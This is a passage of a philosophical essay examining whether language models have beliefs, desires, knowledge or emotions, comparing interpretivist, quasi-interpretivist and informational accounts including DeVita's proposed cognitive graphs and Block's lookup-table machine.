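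Belief is not on their list of rich concepts. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) extends the warning to "knows", "believes" and "thinks". He calls these terms philosophically loaded and says they make people see language models as more human-like than they are.

### Functional emotions

DeVita's unpublished paper *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026) turns these warnings into an argument against interpretivism. An interpretivist can say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that the language model Claude wants to answer questions, because those descriptions make sense of their behaviour. DeVita replies that a description can make sense of behaviour without being accurate. He thinks interpretivists ascribe too many mental states to machines. He also objects that their vocabulary is theory-laden, because nobody agrees on what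 belief, desire or knowledge is, and psychologistic, because people normally use these words for states of minds and brains.

His main example is a 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers found representations of emotion concepts inside a language model. These became active in contexts that might evoke the emotion in a person, and they influenced what the model wrote. The researchers said the model had "functional emotions". DeVita objects that philosophers and psychologists disagree about what an emotion is. William James thought it was a kind of feeling, Martha Nussbaum thinks it includes a judgement, and others think it is an experience of something as good or bad. A machine with functional emotions would have to function as the correct theory says emotions do, and nobody knows which theory is correct.

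The example is less damaging to interpretivism than DeVita suggests. The researchers found inner states that carry information about emotional contexts and affect the model's output, so their evidence was information and use, as in the Othello experiment, and not just the model's conversation. An informational theorist could have made the discovery and chosen the same misleading name for it. The researchers also defined functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people with a given emotion. One can check whether a model has such patterns without deciding between James and Nussbaum, although a reader who skips the definition may well be misled.

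### What the interpretivist ascribes

DeVita assumes that anyone who ascribes a belief to a system also ascribes some psychology to it, conscious or unconscious, with neural states underneath. Interpretivists deny this. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that interpretivism allows a system to have beliefs, desires and intentions without being conscious or intelligent. An interpretivist who says that Claude wants to answer a question is therefore claiming much less than DeVita supposes. DeVita could insist that "want" means more than that, but then interpretivism would be wrong about people too. The fact that machines have no brains would not show that it is.

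Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case in which beliefs and intentions would help to explain what a language model does. They start from the opposing view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, and passes on what people have written without having any attitudes of its own. On this view, its words get their meaning from human authors, even in many new sentences. If a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with "Plato", the result is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure come from human text. DeVita similarly says that the output of language models means something to us because their words can refer to things through causal chains that run back to earlier users of those words.

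The explanation is harder to apply when a model invents a name. Suppose a model designs a new board game and calls it "Velm". No human author ever used the word for that game, so its reference can't come from the training text. If the model intended to name the game, that intention would explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald do not assert that language models have intentions, but they point out that interpretivists can use this simple explanation. DeVita could say that "Velm" refers to the game only once a user has read about it and adopted the name, but he would then have to deny that the model's first use of the word referred to anything.

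### Patterns, characters and observations

Dennett later called the patterns that an interpreter finds "real patterns". In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) apply this idea to the characters that people seem to meet when they talk to a chatbot. They compare such a character to a glider in the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which the squares of a grid turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a shape that travels across the grid although no square moves, and thinking in terms of gliders helps us predict what the grid will do. They argue that, similarly, we can predict a conversation efficiently only if we ascribe beliefs and desires to the character.

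Keeling and Street are answering Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting character is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and only a transcript connects them. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment and is told that it is the same doctor, because each one reads the notes. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model, unlike two doctors, are alike in every relevant respect. More fundamentally, they hold that the user and the model create the character together, as players create characters in a role-playing game, and that it isn't inside any copy of the model.

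This defends the character's persistence, but it makes over-ascription look like a bigger problem. In one of Keeling and Street's examples, Roberta plays a ruthless queen who snaps at a bard whenever he speaks out of turn. They hold that the queen has a mind distinct from Roberta's. Yet we can predict the next outburst equally well from Roberta's beliefs about how such a queen would behave, so the queen's mind adds nothing to the prediction. Someone could likewise explain a chatbot's behaviour by saying that the model is producing what a helpful assistant would write.

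Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, answer the complaint about theory by not starting from one. They are not interpretivists, since they take no position on what it is to have a belief. They begin with what they regard as plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then add the principles that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, that anything that knows something believes it, and that anything that answers a question performs an action and so has intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

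They also criticise an inference that DeVita comes close to making when he writes that Deep Blue may be processing data "instead of pondering chess moves". A painting by van Gogh consists of pigments in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is nothing more. Deep Blue's processing likewise doesn't rule out thought, since thinking about chess may consist in some kind of processing. DeVita has a better reply to the first step of their argument. People evolved to read the minds of creatures with similar brains, so he expects this ability to mislead them when they meet a fluent machine. If so, we can't treat "ChatGPT understands the question" as a neutral observation, because it is a product of the habit in dispute.

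### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers prefers to change the vocabulary. He agrees that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms with many human associations, and notes that AI researchers already talk about a system's models, goals and probabilities. His generalised propositional attitudes are meant to cover all of these. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, even if it has no mind. He expects researchers to refine these categories as they learn more about AI systems.

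In his later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would treat it as believing p. Interpretivists use the same condition to explain what belief is, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief". So a philosopher who thinks that belief requires consciousness can still use the interpretivist's method and agree that a language model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

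Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this makes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires too easy to have. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. Congdon thinks that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and that we eventually have to find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He adds that if a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, which makes them look more like predictions about a text than a state of mind.

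Chalmers had considered this kind of instability in his paper on interpretability. On many subjects a model gives the same answer however it is asked, which suggests a stable belief. Where the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests that the model makes different judgements at different times. This describes some cases reasonably well, but what a model says while playing a villain may not be a judgement. An actor who says on stage that he has poisoned the king does not believe it, even during the scene. An interpreter can allow for acting only by including a wider range of behaviour, such as what the model says once it stops playing the part.

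DeVita thinks that explanations using quasi-attitudes are psychological only in name. A model might have complex inner states unlike anything in human psychology, and someone who asks only how its behaviour can be interpreted could miss them. That is a fair criticism of a purely behavioural method. But quasi-interpretivism removes the implication that bothered him most, because it explicitly allows that a quasi-belief needn't be a mental state. It does less about theory-ladenness, because to find out what a system quasi-believes, we still have to assume that it acts rationally on its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and we get that assumption from our ordinary view of people. Chalmers defends a version of this assumption for any system that has goals and a model of the world. He thinks that believing and desiring plausibly consist partly in acting in ways one believes will bring about what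 one desires.

### One move, two logs

Every version of the interpretivist's method faces a further difficulty. Chalmers hopes that researchers will one day build a thought logger, a tool that takes in facts about an AI system's computations and lists that system's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log for a chess program includes the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

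*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract of 2026, questions whether there is always a single correct log. If the only constraint is that the attitudes make the system's behaviour and organisation look rational, several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy it. For the chess program, a second log could contain the goal of losing and a credence of 0.8 that the queen's move will lose. This log would make equally good sense of the move, just as the mirror interpretation made sense of Ana's umbrella. The logger's output would then depend on choices its designers made in advance. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints.

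The difference between these two logs matters for safety research. It would help to know that a pattern in the program occurs only in positions where its own king is exposed, since that would connect the program's states to the board independently of its goals. Chalmers allows for such evidence, because his interpreter has access to the weights and activations as well as behaviour. Relying more on this evidence makes the logger less dependent on interpretation alone, which makes an informational alternative attractive.

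### Cognitive graphs

DeVita's own proposal is an alternative of this sort. He wants to describe what an AI system does as a series of relations between states of information, without using psychological terms, and he calls a diagram of those relations a cognitive graph. He then uses possible worlds to describe the content of the states. The basic graph has three parts, a query, an information base and an output:

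1. Someone asks "What colour is the sky?" The question divides the possible worlds according to their answers to it.
2. The system compares these possible answers with its information base, which comes from its training data.
3. It rules out the answers that don't fit, or gives each a weight.
4. It produces a sentence that expresses what is left.

DeVita defines three kinds of state by varying the last two steps. They correspond roughly to knowledge, belief and desire.

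| State | What the system does with the answers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| K-state | Reduces them to a single answer, which is true | "I know that the sky is blue" |
| B-state | Gives each a certainty between 0 and 1 | "I believe that the sky is blue" |
| D-state | Ranks them relative to a goal | The answer with the highest rank |

Suppose the question allows four answers and the system assigns the following numbers. For the last column, suppose the system's goal is to describe a sky for a dramatic poster.

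| Answer | Certainty | Rank score for a correct answer | Rank score for a dramatic poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale blue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Deep blue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Grey | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The certainties describe a B-state. If the goal is to answer correctly, the scores can equal the certainties, and the system outputs "pale blue". If the goal is drama, it outputs "red", which has the lowest certainty. DeVita allows the goal to come from the user or from within the system. If the information base had ruled out everything except pale blue, and the sky really was pale blue, the system would have been in a K-state.

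The graphs combine Hintikka's sets of worlds with the questions that Yalcin and Hoek used to divide them. DeVita also offers a sketch of how a machine might get from a question to an answer, and he leaves experimenters to connect the sketch with real systems.

### Words or worlds

The B-state needs some repair before anyone could use it. To report its confidence, the system should add the probabilities of the answers that make its sentence true. DeVita suggests that it could average the probabilities instead. In the table, the probability that the sky is some shade of blue is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, since it can't be both shades at once, but the average of the two figures is only 0.35. Averaging all four gives 0.25 however the system distributes its certainty, because four probabilities that add up to 1 always average 1/4.

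A deeper problem is that DeVita's answers are colour words, and he treats synonyms of "blue" as separate possibilities with different probabilities. Sentences that differ only by a synonym are true in exactly the same worlds, so on a possible-worlds account they express one proposition, which can have only one probability. The different probabilities make more sense as a language model's chances of producing each word. A model may be much more likely to write "blue" than "azure" because "azure" is rare, regardless of how confident it is about the sky. Anyone looking for a B-state in a model would have to separate its uncertainty about the world from its choice of words.

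The D-state also leaves out much of what makes desire useful in explanations. In Stalnaker's account, desires guide action only together with beliefs. DeVita's D-state goes from a query to an output, and nothing in the graph connects its ranking to a B-state. A website that sorts flights by price would be in a D-state whenever someone used it. To explain why a chess program sacrifices its queen, we need a graph that combines a goal with an expectation about what the move will lead to.

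### A table that answers questions

Suppose a program contains a two-column table, and one row has "What colour is the sky?" on the left and "I know that the sky is blue" on the right. When asked the question, the program finds the row and prints a single answer, which is true. If this is enough for a K-state, K-states are as easy to have as quasi-beliefs.

DeVita's condition for having a generalised attitude is that a system "must be interpretable as handling queries and information" in roughly the way the graph shows. The program is easy to interpret this way, since one can say that the row stands for the possible answers, with every answer except "blue" already excluded. DeVita could object that the program never divides up worlds or rules any out, but his condition concerns how a system can be interpreted. So an account meant to replace interpretivism ends with an interpretivist condition,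 in which the interpreter ascribes queries and information instead of Dennett's beliefs and desires.

He needs the condition because a graph doesn't pick out anything in a machine until somebody decides which of the machine's physical states count as the query, the information base and the output. He could make that decision less arbitrary by requiring the steps to correspond to what happens inside the system. When he compares his approach with quasi-interpretivism, he says he wants to match interpretation to the empirical facts, much as a biologist looks for the neural causes of an animal's behaviour, but adds that the two approaches may turn out to agree. He also suggests that the information base is something like a transformer's residual stream, the set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. But those activations concern the text the model is currently processing, while most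 of what it learned in training is in its weights. A K-state would have to involve both, and a researcher would have to test for it with probes and interventions, as Li and colleagues did for the Othello board.

Even a confirmed graph would not settle what the system's states are about. Suppose Ana asks what colour the sky is while looking at a red sunset, and the system answers "blue" because most texts say so. The answer is true, and the system is in a K-state, if she meant the sky in general, but the answer is false if she meant the sky in front of her. The system's processing could be the same in both cases, so something else has to determine what her question means. DeVita can appeal to how people use the words, as he does to explain why language models' outputs are meaningful. But this explanation relies on human speakers who already mean things, and the informational accounts are meant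 to explain how any state comes to mean something.

The truth of the answer raises a similar question. In one passage DeVita has the system compare the possible answers with its information base "to determine which ones are true". If the base settled what was true, no answer that agreed with it could be wrong. Suppose all the texts in the training data said that the sky was green. The system would answer "green" with complete certainty. The sensible verdict is that this is a B-state with certainty 1 and false content. To reach it, DeVita has to compare the output with the real sky and assume that the system's state is about the sky's colour, not about what people write. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and the graph contains no rule for solving it.

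It is also unclear whether the graphs avoid the concepts of human psychology. DeVita chose his three states because they resemble knowledge, belief and desire, so he is still looking for machine counterparts of human attitudes. Shevlin and Halina hoped that new terms would capture what is distinctive about machines. A term for the facts that some language models can complete in only one direction, for example, would describe a feature of those models that neither "belief" nor "B-state" describes.

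### Theory in the other accounts

Replacing interpretivism with an informational account doesn't by itself reduce the number of things that count as believers. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the informational conditions too, and the definition of knowledge used in distributed computing applies even to puddles. An informational theorist who wants to exclude these has to add conditions, and choosing them requires some idea of what belief or knowledge should be like.

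She also has to make assumptions before she can say what information a state carries. Dretske took channel conditions for granted, the robot's designer chose the runs, and what the state of Dennett's vending machine represented changed with what its users wanted from it. Anyone who relies on probabilities has to specify what kind, and anyone who relies on functions has to specify which effects of a state explain why it exists. Philosophers disagree about both. If one contested assumption is enough to make an account theory-laden, all these accounts are theory-laden.

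That alone is no reason to reject them, because measurement always depends on some theory. A mercury thermometer is useful only if mercury expands fairly evenly as it warms. Physicists can test this assumption with other instruments, without relying on the thermometer. So it matters whether someone can test an account's assumptions without already knowing what the state is about.

Some informational assumptions meet this standard. If two engineers disagree about whether a gust of wind can push the robot two steps at once, they can measure the wind. Biologists can investigate what killed the bacteria that swam the wrong way, though the answer may not settle what the bacteria's magnets indicate. Stalnaker's optimal conditions meet it less well, because nobody can list them for Ana's rain state without already knowing that the state is about rain. He also defines belief partly by its role in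 satisfying desires, which belongs to the same common-sense psychology that Lewis used.

Interpretivists can claim some independent support too, because their predictions about a machine will often fail if it isn't rational in the way they assume. But successful predictions don't always show which interpretation is correct, as the two chess logs illustrate. Chalmers makes a more modest case for attitudes. He accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better, but he thinks people may find the description too complicated to understand, and that it won't explain why the system acted as it did.

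Researchers can report that a pattern in the Othello network carries information about square E6 and that changing the pattern changes the network's moves. This requires assumptions about probability and causation, but none about the nature of belief. If they also say that the network believes that E6 is black, they need a theory of belief, whichever account they favour. Chalmers thinks that part of the remaining dispute may be verbal, because there are several notions of belief and a system may satisfy some but not others.

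### Block's machine

Philosophers have also used "psychologism" for something different from the fault that DeVita describes. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block gave this name to the view that behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of inner processing produces it. He argued for this view using an imaginary machine.

The machine has to hold a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in that time. Block imagines that programmers list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, and store the list in the machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but it only looks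 up strings. Block concludes that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, not the machine.

Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, after 20 turns there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations to prepare for, and the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Language models don't work like this. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that is not in their training data. Block's argument, however, requires only that the machine be conceivable. If it is, then behaving intelligently, and being disposed to keep doing so for an hour, is not the same as being intelligent.

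The example is awkward for anyone who defines belief by the interpretation of behaviour alone, since the machine would be as interpretable as the people whose replies it copies. An interpretivist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or she can say that its stored list, once we know about it, explains its replies better than beliefs would. The second answer makes inner processing relevant to whether something has beliefs. Lewis could also give that answer, because his interpreter knows how Karl works inside.

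An informational account doesn't automatically give the right answer either. An Othello machine of the same kind would store a legal reply for every possible list of moves, and at each point in a game it would be at one entry in its table. If every game that leads to that entry leaves E6 black, then by Dretske's definition the machine's state would carry the information that E6 is black. But nothing in the machine would correspond to E6 in general. Changing an entry would change one reply in one line of play, and no single change would make the machine treat E6 as white without affecting how it treats the rest of the board. Li and colleagues could make that kind of change in their network.

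An informational theorist has to require, as Harding does, that a system use the information it carries in order to distinguish the network from the table. This commits the theorist to something like psychologism in Block's sense, and more firmly than an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour. She can count this as an advantage, because it explains why two players that make the same moves may differ in what they represent. Psychologists rely on the same idea when they deny that ToMnet attributes beliefs to anyone, even though it passes the test. DeVita's comparison with neural explanations suggests that he would agree with them about inner processing. But to exclude the table of questions and answers, he would have to replace "interpretable as" in his definition with a requirement about what the system actually does.
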